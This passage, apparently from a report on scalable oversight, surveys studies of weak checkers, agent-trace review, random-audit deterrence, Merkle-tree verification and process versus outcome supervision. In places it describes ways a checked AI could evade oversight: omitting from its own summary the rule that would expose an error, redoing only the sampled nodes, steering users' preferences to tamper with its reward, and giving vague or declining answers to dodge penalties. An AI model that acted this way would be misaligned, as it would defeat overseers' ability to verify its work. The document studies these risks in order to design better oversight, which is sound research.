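Even when a checker can't do a task itself, guidance can sometimes help it judge an answer. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 work out the grammar of 48 invented languages from 100 example translations each and write a short summary of the rules for each language. They gave the summaries, along with glossaries, to much weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest, translated no better with the summary than with the glossary alone. But when it only had to decide whether a proposed translation was correct, the summary raised its accuracy from 51%, roughly chance, to 64%.

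The design of the test may explain the difference. Each wrong translation used the right vocabulary and broke exactly one rule, so the model could reject it by noticing a single violation, whereas producing a translation required applying all the relevant rules at once and getting every word right. Gemma-3-12B, a somewhat stronger model, translated worse when the summary grew beyond a certain length, but longer summaries did not make it worse at checking translations, where its accuracy reached 77%.

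The summary also helped when used alongside the examples it came from. Gemma translated 43% of phrases correctly with the best summary alone, 40% with all 100 examples alone, and 50% with both. This somewhat supports the design the book researchers would have preferred, in which labellers use a model's summaries but can still consult the text.

The experiment is only modestly encouraging about weak checkers. At 64% accuracy, Qwen still got more than a third of its decisions wrong. The invented languages also had clear rules that fit into 150 tokens, and a cooperative model wrote the summary. If the system under review writes the summary that its checker depends on, it can leave out the rule that would expose its mistake.

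### Checklists and lists of claims

A grader can also judge a finished piece of work in parts by using a rubric, a list of criteria marked one at a time. PaperBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to assess whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Each rubric is a tree with the whole replication at the top, its main components below, and items specific enough to pass or fail at the bottom. The grader marks only the bottom items, and the score for each higher item is a weighted average of the scores directly below it.

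The weights address one problem with the clause score by letting a central result count for more than a minor setting. But complete checking still takes a lot of work. The rubrics contain 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper. Even at two minutes an item, a person would need almost 14 hours to grade one attempt at one paper, and OpenAI has a model do the grading instead. Writing the rubrics also took expert work, with help from the papers' authors. That is possible for a published result that many agents will try to reproduce, but for new research, nobody may know in advance what the rubric should contain.

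When there is no rubric, people can check the text claim by claim, as the readers in *FABLES* did with book summaries. A model often splits the text into claims for them, and this step can introduce mistakes. For example, a model might shorten "The drug lowered blood pressure, but only in patients over 60" to "The drug lowered blood pressure". A checker may then mark the claim as false although the original sentence was true. If the original sentence is false because the drug worked in younger patients too, a checker may mark the shortened claim as true and miss the error. The model can also skip a claim. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI fact-checker that splits sentences into claims, and had to warn them that it might leave some out.

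Even a reasonable list of small checks may not improve the final judgment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, built an automatic system to judge answers to difficult two-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke each answer into claims that a web search could confirm. A second stage searched for each claim and labelled it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude then combined the labels into a verdict. The system did no better than asking a model the original question directly. An argument can consist mostly of true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion, and Claude had to detect this at the last stage from much the same position as a first-time reader.

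### Help that makes people surer without making them right

The studies described so far mostly favour smaller questions, but several experiments with people checking AI work have had disappointing results. Some of these experiments involve agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using a web browser. An agent usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps, which seems to give the user a ready-made list of small things to check.

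Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of traces of an agent's steps at Microsoft, with 12 participants in each. In the first study, people used an agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, although they could read the agent's steps. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

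The researchers next tried three ways of condensing the trace. People recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so these numbers are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. They had judged whether the plan made sense without establishing whether each step had worked.

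For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Every participant used both this display and the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when correctly finding an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

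The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 people, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The increase in confidence is more worrying, though it is also uncertain. One likely cause is that the checklist showed a green tick beside every requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, so if the agent was wrong, the tick was wrong too. A person who only reads the tick has not made a local check. Checking item by item also had limits, as one participant noted, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough could not be judged from any single item.

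Recchia and colleagues tested more directly whether smaller questions help people check an answer. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an artificial language. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half the participants also received a list of smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of the word "klaku".

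The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done just as well by believing it every time. Doing research also made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. This is a particular danger with lists of small questions, because most of the statements in a wrong answer may be true, and confirming each one makes people more confident in the answer.

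The result was partly due to the lists. Experts thought only about 40% of the smaller questions were likely to help a non-expert. The questions also required knowledge that a non-expert may not gain from 20 minutes of research. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. This difference disappeared in a second group, which received $15 per correct answer and had more freedom over how long to spend. Ten more people worked without AI help and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

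The material a person sees alongside the question seems to matter a great deal. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right on only 60% of them.

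Seeing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy barely changed, from 62% to 64%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong they did worse than people with no help. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Of all the versions the researchers tried, only the one that showed quotations without the AI's opinions improved overall accuracy.

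By this standard, the book project's setup was good. Labellers compared summaries with the passage in front of them, without seeing any model's recommendation about which to prefer. The redesigned agent display also gave people evidence, but showed the agent's own verdict next to it.

The benefit of the quotations did not last, however. Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of people, whose unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people significantly less accurate than they were without it. An organization that tested such an aid only once, on newcomers, could keep using it after it had begun to make people less accurate.

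## How auditing a random sample can deter errors in the rest

OpenAI's book trees averaged slightly more than 220 nodes. A reviewer who audits 10 summaries in a tree of 220 leaves 210 unchecked. The audits can still improve those 210 if whoever wrote them knew that audits were coming but couldn't predict which summaries would be checked. Ticket inspections work the same way on trains, where most passengers buy a ticket even though inspectors don't check most journeys.

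### The argument for deterrence

The worker in this argument may be a person, a company or an AI model.

1. The worker finishes every node and hands over all the intermediate results, and from then on cannot change them. This is commitment.
2. Only then does the reviewer draw some nodes at random and make a local check of each.
3. A bad result that escapes the audit gains the worker something, such as the time saved by skimming a chapter. A bad result that the reviewer finds brings a penalty, which is large enough to outweigh the chance of escaping.
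4. During the work, nothing distinguishes the nodes that the reviewer will draw from the others, so the calculation in step 3 is the same for every node.
5. The worker therefore does best to do every node well, including the ones that nobody will ever read.

The argument applies to workers who can choose how careful to be. It gives nobody a skill they lack.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems. It starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. In the paper's version, a "solver" model may give a persuasive wrong answer, and an "auditor" model decides whether to have the answer examined more closely. The paper says a model has an "incentive" towards a behaviour if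 training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that must justify their proposals to one another and face random checks of their claims. Neither paper is about task trees, but an auditor can sample the recorded results in a tree in much the same way.

### What ten audits can find

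Suppose that *k* of the *N* nodes in a tree are bad, and the reviewer audits *m* different nodes, each with the same chance of selection. Write C(*N*, *m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* nodes from *N*. Of these possible samples, C(*N* − *k*, *m*) contain only good nodes. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad node is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

For ten audits in a tree of 220 nodes, this gives:

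| Bad nodes | Share of the tree | Chance of catching at least one | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 11 | 5% | 41% | 0.5 |
| 44 | 20% | 90% | 2 |

Ten audits will probably expose a worker who got a fifth of the nodes wrong, but they will almost certainly miss a single bad node. The chance of auditing any particular node is *m*/*N*, so a reviewer would have to audit 198 of the 220 to catch that one 90% of the time. Sampling can keep the rate of errors down, but it does little to prevent or catch an isolated error, even a serious one such as a mistake in the summary of the chapter where the murderer confesses.

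In a large tree, the chance that auditing *m* random nodes catches at least one bad node is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*, where *s* is the share of nodes that are bad. If 5% of the nodes are bad, auditing ten catches at least one bad node about 40% of the time, whether the tree has 220 nodes or 220,000.

### How large the penalty must be

A 5% chance of detection can still be enough to deter a worker who has a lot to lose. Let *p* be the audit rate, *g* the gain from a bad node that escapes, and *L* the penalty for one that the reviewer finds. The worker gains *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so the expected result of doing a node badly is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Bad work doesn't pay if this is negative, which means

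pL > (1 − p)g, or equivalently L/g > (1 − p)/p.

With 10 audits in 220 nodes, the probability *p* that a given node is audited is 1/22, so the penalty must exceed 21 times the gain to deter a false report. Bańka and Chudziak get the same condition when a false report takes as much effort to write as a true one. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the solver keeps the gain even after detection, so the penalty must exceed 22 times the gain.

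A penalty of 21 times the gain is small compared with the value of the whole job. Suppose a worker caught with one bad node loses the pay for all 220. The effort saved by skipping a node is normally worth less than the pay for that node, so the penalty is more than 220 times the gain. Skipping more nodes doesn't help the worker. With 11 bad nodes, the gain is 11 times as large, but the chance of detection rises from 5% to 41%, so the penalty needs to be only about 16 times the gain from one node.

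The gain may also differ between nodes, since some chapters are more tedious than others. Rearranging the condition shows that each node needs an audit rate above *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the penalty is 21, a node with a gain of 1 needs a rate above 1 in 22, and a node with a gain of 7 needs a rate above 1 in 4. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a problem of this kind, in which an overseer sets and announces an audit probability for each type of report, and the agents then respond in the way that is worst for the overseer.

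### When auditors have incentives too

So far, the reviewer has audited at a fixed rate, whatever the results. In models called inspection games, the reviewer also chooses whether to audit, weighing the cost against the reward for finding something. Suppose that an audit costs the reviewer 1 and each bad node found earns 10. The reviewer breaks even when one node in ten is bad. If the worker is more careful than that, auditing loses money and the reviewer stops, which makes careless work profitable again.

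Agarwal and colleagues calculate the point at which neither side gains by changing its behaviour:

share of good work = (c − a) / (c + b)

audit rate = g / D

Here *c* is the auditor's reward for a catch, *a* is the cost of an audit, and *b* is the auditor's penalty for a false alarm. *D* is the difference between the worker's reward for passing and its punishment for failing. In the example, *b* is zero and the share of good work is (10 − 1)/10, or 90%. Doubling *D* by making the punishment harsher halves the audit rate but leaves the share of bad work at 10%.

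*Proof of Sampling* (2024) describes the same problem in computer networks with no central operator. It cites earlier work finding that in most of these networks, each participant who checks transactions does best by cheating some of the time, and it proposes a protocol in which honest work is the only equilibrium. An organization that employs its own reviewers can address the problem more easily by fixing the audit rate in advance and paying reviewers for careful audits, whether or not they find errors.

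Agarwal and colleagues instead keep adjusting the rewards during training. In their experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters either wrote a program or declined, and a second model tried to write a test that the program would fail. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses with changing rewards, but stayed at about 60% with fixed ones. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the model trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with simple fixed rewards (57% against 84%), but it declined much more often and solved fewer tasks. The researchers trained each version only once. They also ran every program against known tests before assigning rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether occasional audits would have been enough.

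### Fixing the results before drawing the sample

If the worker learns which ten nodes the reviewer has drawn before it hands over the results, it can redo those ten and leave the other 210 as they are. Developers who run a book-summary model themselves can prevent this by saving every summary before they draw the sample. Preventing such changes is harder when the worker keeps the intermediate results, and harder still when a model has written a report in one go, because any explanation it later gives of how it reached a conclusion is a new output written for the reviewer.

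Researchers in outsourced computing have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. SETI@home used volunteers' home computers to search radio signals for signs of alien life, and gave the volunteers points for completed work. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) reports that someone released a modified version of the SETI@home software that did no computation and returned made-up results. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001) had already proposed ways to discourage paid participants from claiming credit for work they had not done. *Uncheatable grid computing* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2004) asked how a supervisor can be sure that a participant has processed every item on a long list when the participant returns only the interesting results.

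Two members of that team, Murugesan and Du, use a search for new drugs to illustrate the problem in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*. A customer pays a participant $200 to test 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together and report the best 100. The customer can't tell from the list whether the participant tested all the others.

Their solution uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string so that nobody can practically find different data with the same string. The participant hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those strings in pairs, and continues until a single string is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The participant sends the final string to the supervisor, who only then names the results to be checked. For each one, the participant returns the result and the few neighbouring strings needed to recompute the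 final string. If the participant has changed a result since sending the final string, the recomputed string won't match it. The supervisor also recalculates the selected results, since the hashes show only that they have not changed.

In a test with molecule-matching software, the supervisor checked 1,000 scores out of 10 billion, and the participant had to send 0.53 megabytes instead of 20 gigabytes. With only one score in ten million checked, a separate penalty for each bad score would have to be about ten million times the gain from it to deter cheating. Withholding the whole payment when the sample reveals skipped work is much more effective, because a participant who skips 1% of the work saves at most 1% of the payment and escapes detection less than once in 20,000 attempts.

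Guessing is harder to deter. A contractor checking radio signals for alien life can answer "no" every time and almost always be right. If "no" is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who checks one answer in 22 catches only one guess in 2,200, so the fine must be about 2,200 times the reward. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore also require a hash of all the intermediate steps, which the contractor can't produce without doing the computation. The fine then needs to be only 22 times the reward.

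Similar methods can now check which AI model produced an answer. A cloud provider could save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and a full cryptographic proof that the right model ran can take minutes per query. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduce this to milliseconds by checking samples of the computation. One check may miss a substitution, but repeated queries make detection more likely, and the researchers consider the method well suited to providers who face penalties. The method can confirm that the right model ran, but it relies on a correct value to compare against, which exists for a model's computation or a molecule score but not for a summary.

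### Predictable audits, weak penalties and poor checkers

If a reviewer always reads only the opening chapters, the audit rate for the rest of the book is zero, and no penalty can deter bad work there. Uneven audit rates cause a milder version of this problem. To select nodes for labelling, the book project picked a random depth in the tree, then a random node at that depth. Ten audits chosen this way would give each passage summary only about a 1.2% chance of selection, so deterring a bad one would take a penalty more than 79 times the gain. The project was collecting training labels, so it did not need to deter anyone.

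A penalty also works only if the worker has something to lose. Belenkiy and colleagues assume that contractors get a job only if they have enough credit to pay the fine, and point out that high fines make it harder for contractors to take part. An AI model has no money to forfeit, so the nearest equivalent to a fine is a lower reward during training.

Poor checkers weaken deterrence by missing bad work and by condemning good work. Suppose that a checker recognizes a bad node with probability *d* and wrongly rejects a good one with probability *e*. A careful worker then also risks the penalty, and the condition becomes

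p(d − e)L > (1 − pd)g.

With ten audits in 220 and a checker with *d* = 80% and *e* = 10%, the penalty must be about 30 times the gain to deter careless work. With the small model that judged translations into invented languages with 64% accuracy, it would have to be about 76 times the gain, assuming the model was equally likely to be wrong about good and bad translations. When *d* equals *e*, no penalty works, because careful and careless workers are equally likely to be penalized.

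A model that makes an honest mistake, such as confusing two sisters in a novel, gains nothing by it, and a larger penalty doesn't help it tell the sisters apart. But the penalty may make the model more evasive. The solver in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment learned to decline more tasks, and a summarizer could learn to write "the family argues", which is too vague for a reviewer to mark wrong.

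Audits can still help with honest mistakes by showing the reviewer what to look for elsewhere. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system for finding wrong solutions that coding benchmarks have accepted as correct. The system picks one AI agent's solution to a task at random and examines it closely. If it finds a defect, it runs the test that exposed the defect on every other solution to the same task, because agents often fail for the same reason. A reviewer who finds that a book summary has confused two sisters can likewise search the other 219 nodes for the sisters' names. This works for errors that recur in a recognizable form, and it doesn't depend on deterrence.

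### Village roads in Indonesia

The best evidence here that audits change behaviour comes from 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly chose 283 of them and told officials there, before construction began, that government auditors would inspect the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials who had stolen money risked public disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

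Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also had test roads built to learn how much material is lost during honest construction. According to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, the announced audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%.

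Officials evidently stole less because they expected an audit. But the experiment compared only rare audits with certain ones, so we can't tell from it how well auditing, say, one village in five would have worked. The results also show how much deterrence depends on the checker. At an audit rate of 100%, any penalty should deter theft if auditors recognize it, yet almost a fifth of the money still went missing. Olken attributes this to auditors mostly finding procedural faults, which seldom amounted to proof of a crime.

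Some of the corruption may also have changed form. In the audited villages, officials gave more project jobs to members of their own families. In a later analysis of the experiment, also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) report that encouraging villagers to monitor the project themselves greatly reduced missing spending where there was no official audit, but not where there was one. People may check less when they know that someone else is checking, and this could also happen among readers of an audited report.

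### Spot checks between AI agents

Bańka and Chudziak tested random audits on two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One played a trader who proposed transactions, and the other played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. The trader supported each proposal with up to four claims, such as that the risk was within the agreed limit. In the main comparison, the risk manager audited 30% of proposals. The researchers varied what the trader gained from an approval and what it lost for failing an audit.

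If the trader responded to incentives as the deterrence condition assumes, it would report honestly only when the chance of detection was at least gain/(gain + penalty). The table compares this threshold with what happened.

| Gain | Penalty | Detection rate needed | Audit rate | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 0.2% |
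| 1 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.0% |

Audits were frequent enough to deter cheating only in the last row, but the trader hardly ever got a bad proposal approved in any row. In another part of the experiment, the rate of bad approvals stayed below 1% even without audits. GPT-4.1 was probably not trying very hard to cheat.

Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one randomly chosen claim kept bad approvals about as rare as checking all four, which they take as evidence of strong deterrence. But the single-claim audits found essentially no violations, while 26% of the full audits failed. With so little cheating to deter, the result doesn't show that checking one claim in four is enough. The best sign of deterrence is that audits failed slightly less often under the heaviest penalty (17% instead of 20%).

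### Auditing whether researchers understand AI-written work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) proposes random audits of the people who supervise AI systems, in response to the growing volume of AI-written research code, which people no longer review as closely as they once did. In the open-source AI projects it examined, reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-written code by mid-2026 as they had per thousand lines of all code in early 2024.

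The auditors would sample "contributions", such as a completed experiment or a change in how a company trains its models. Each would count as one contribution however many AI agents and pieces of code went into it. The auditors could choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs that nobody had read the work. The people responsible would then explain the work in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions.

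The auditors grade the contributors' understanding in five areas. At least one person present must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the software and the process behind the main decisions. For the findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the field understands. The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. A single critical gap in knowledge results in failure.

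The large-tree formula gives the number of audits needed. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the proposal recommends relying more on warning signs when failures are rare.

A company can store a set of summaries in advance, but not its employees' understanding. Under the proposal, auditors therefore prepare without telling the contributors and call the meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to study. Contributors must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, and auditors can ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers.

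After a failed audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the responsible people have fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. But the proposal rules out disciplinary action and bad performance reviews, partly to reduce the temptation to cheat. A researcher who approves code without reading it therefore saves time, while the team or company bears most of the penalty. Whether that penalty deters the researcher depends on how much a delayed release matters to them. The proposal treats deterrence as a secondary benefit and cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more.

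Passing a comprehension audit would show that people understand the work, which makes them more likely to notice a mistake, but they can understand an experiment thoroughly and still be wrong about it. No AI company has tried these audits yet. The suggested pilot would not require a company to restrict development after a failure, so it could test whether auditors can recognize poor understanding, but not whether the threat of a halted release makes researchers read the code.

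## What sampled and step-by-step checks do to a model in training

The Indonesian officials stole less because they had heard that auditors were coming. In training, by contrast, an audit affects a model only through the score it produces. After each batch of work, an algorithm makes outputs that scored well more likely and outputs that scored badly less likely, so a threatened penalty that never becomes a score does not change the model.

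Rare audits are, in one respect, less of a problem when training a model than when hiring a contractor. A careless contractor gains something whenever a bad node escapes, so deterrence at an audit rate of one in 22 took a penalty of more than 21 times the gain. A model gets no such benefit from skimming a chapter. If developers give no reward for unaudited nodes, bad work earns less than good work on average at any audit rate above zero, and even a mild penalty pushes the model in the right direction. The gain returns if training also rewards something that careless work provides, such as brevity. Otherwise, the drawback of rare audits is a noisier training signal.

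### Rewarding a random share of the nodes

Suppose that an auditor would give a node the reward *r*, and that the audit rate is *p*. The training program gives *r*/*p* to each audited node and nothing to the others. The average reward is then *p* × *r*/*p* = *r*, the same as if auditors had checked everything. The variance, which measures how widely the rewards scatter around that average, is

p × (r/p)² − r² = r² × (1 − p)/p.

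At an audit rate of *p* = 1/22, the variance is 21 times the squared reward. A node that deserves a reward of 1 gets 22 when someone checks it and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* also appears in the deterrence condition, where it sets the size of the penalty.

The noise averages out over many nodes. For *n* similar nodes, the variance of the average reward is 21*r*²/*n*, so reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the reward takes 2,100 nodes, or nearly ten books. Auditors check about 95 of those nodes.

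Dividing by *p* makes ten audited nodes count as much as 220, but it adds no information. Developers would get the same result by training on the ten alone and adjusting the model 22 times as strongly. The unaudited nodes contribute nothing to training, but the model can still improve at them. The same model writes every node, and what it learns from one passage may carry over to others, as it did when OpenAI trained its summarizer only on the openings of books.

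The same problem arises in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Amodei and colleagues' proposal to reveal the reward on only some attempts. Their baseline ignored the unrewarded attempts, and they expected it to learn very slowly. They hoped to find methods that also used those attempts and learned almost as fast as if people had judged every one.

### Estimating the missing rewards

One such method is to train a reward model on the audited nodes and let it score the rest. Amodei and colleagues described how this might work for a cleaning robot. The answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection fairly well, and visible dirt predicts that answer. The robot could learn mostly from these easily obtained signals, with an occasional real inspection. They suggested giving predicted rewards less weight when the prediction is uncertain. They also thought such a robot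 would avoid hiding dirt under a rug, because that breaks the link between the visible signal and the real reward. This requires inspections that continue during training and include looking under the rug.

A reward model replaces noise with a different kind of error. If it has learned to prefer confident summaries to accurate ones, it will do so on all 220 nodes of every book, and averaging won't help. Developers can combine the two approaches by giving every node its predicted reward *r̂* and adding a correction of (*r* − *r̂*)/*p* when an auditor checks it. The average is again *r*, however bad the predictions are, and the variance becomes

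(r − r̂)² × (1 − p)/p.

If the prediction is off by 0.1 for a node that should get 1, the variance is 0.21 instead of 21. The correction doesn't fix the auditors' mistakes, because the auditors determine *r*.

### Who gets the blame for one bad node

Losing the pay for a whole job strongly deters a contractor, who knows which summaries were careless. But a single penalty for the whole job doesn't indicate which summaries were careless, so training on it makes all 220 less likely, including the good ones.

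Suppose that 5% of nodes are bad, that each node has a 1 in 22 chance of being audited, and that one bad audit result penalizes the whole job. A good node will belong to a penalized job about 39% of the time, and a bad node about 42% of the time, so the model has only a small difference to learn from. If only one node in 200 is bad, the figures are about 5% and 9%, so penalties distinguish bad nodes from good ones better as the model improves. When developers reward nodes separately, as Wu and colleagues did in the book project, only the audited bad node gets the low score.

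A shared reward encourages the model to write passage summaries that help later nodes, for example by keeping a clue that becomes important in the last chapter. But it may also encourage the model to leave out facts that would make a later summary look inconsistent. Separate rewards remove both incentives.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, make a similar argument about tampering, which means interfering with the source of one's own reward. In their example, an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could do well by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, the assistant might still influence their preferences, but this wouldn't raise its reward. The researchers present this as a reason to judge single actions, though they note that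 no experiment has yet confirmed it.

When subtasks are rewarded separately, something must also reward making the pieces fit together. Yan and Lipton (2024) study this mathematically in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, using an argumentative essay as an example. One part of the system chooses the arguments and another writes each of them out, while the human supervisor can judge only short texts. Suppose the essay has ten arguments of 300 words each, and each word can earn at most 1 point. A writer that considers only the score for one section might produce 300 elegant words that never make the intended argument, leaving the next section with nothing to build on. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching a section's goal, which here means making the intended argument. The bonus is at least 2 × 10 × 300 = 6,000 points, twice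 what the whole essay could otherwise earn, so the writer can never score higher by sacrificing the argument for elegance.

With this bonus and numerical scores, judging sections is enough for the system to approach the best essay possible under the chosen way of splitting the work. The losses from imperfect sections add up instead of multiplying. This partly addresses Leike and colleagues' concern about small errors growing into larger ones.

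If the supervisor only says which of two sections is better, judging sections may not be enough. These comparisons rank two versions of the same argument but can't show which argument was worth making, so the supervisor may also have to compare outlines. Comparing outlines is easier if the supervisor imagines every argument perfectly written instead of tracking how well the system currently writes each one. But this introduces a bias, and halving the part of the error that depends on section judgments can then take 16 times as many judgments instead of four times as many.

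The proofs assume that every section's goal is achievable and that someone already knows a good way to split the essay. Writing each section well doesn't fix a bad outline. In the book project, a fixed rule split the text, so the model didn't choose an outline, but the project's nodes also had no hand-over bonus.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

A written solution to a maths problem resembles a task tree with a single branch, because each step builds on the problem and the steps before it. Process supervision rewards a model for the quality of those steps, while outcome supervision rewards it only for the final result.

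Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of training on steps and training on final answers in a language task, using school maths problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned by imitating step-by-step solutions written by people. Another was given five worked examples and then trained only on whether its final answers were right. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

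| Training | How a solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Checking only final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as checking each step, and it required one to four tokens of human-written material per problem instead of hundreds. But many more of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly multiplied six masks by two, but wrongly explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

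The researchers also tried rewarding each step as its own episode. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, a reward model trained on people's judgments of steps picked the best, and the solution continued from there. This produced 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty solutions. Training with a reward model that had learned only from final answers worked just as well, producing 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty solutions. That reward model had apparently learned to recognize good steps, since its predictions agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with the outcomes only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that maths may be unusual, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction.

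Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for step-by-step checks on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions from a model based on GPT-4. A reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

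The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which made the comparison uneven. The researchers therefore repeated it at a smaller scale with identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels still gave better results. They labelled each solution only up to its first mistake, so both kinds of label show that a solution is wrong, and step labels also show where the first mistake is.

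Lightman and colleagues preferred to label solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer, because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step. In the smaller experiments, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as when solutions were chosen at random. The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, which is possible for an exam question but not for most reports.

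These experiments trained reward models to choose among finished solutions and did not change the model that wrote them, so they don't show how rewarding steps would affect a model in training. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, also said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond maths.

### Can outcomes teach the steps?

A theoretical result from 2025 weakened the case for collecting step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes need not be fundamentally harder. Given many solutions with only a total score for each, their method looks for step scores whose sums best match the totals. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from a pile of receipts that show only what each customer paid. Developers can then use the estimated step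 scores as if someone had judged the steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in predicting how well a new version of the model will do is at most about

H^1.5 × √(C/n),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of scored solutions, and *C* measures how much more often the new version takes any particular step in a particular situation than the old one did.

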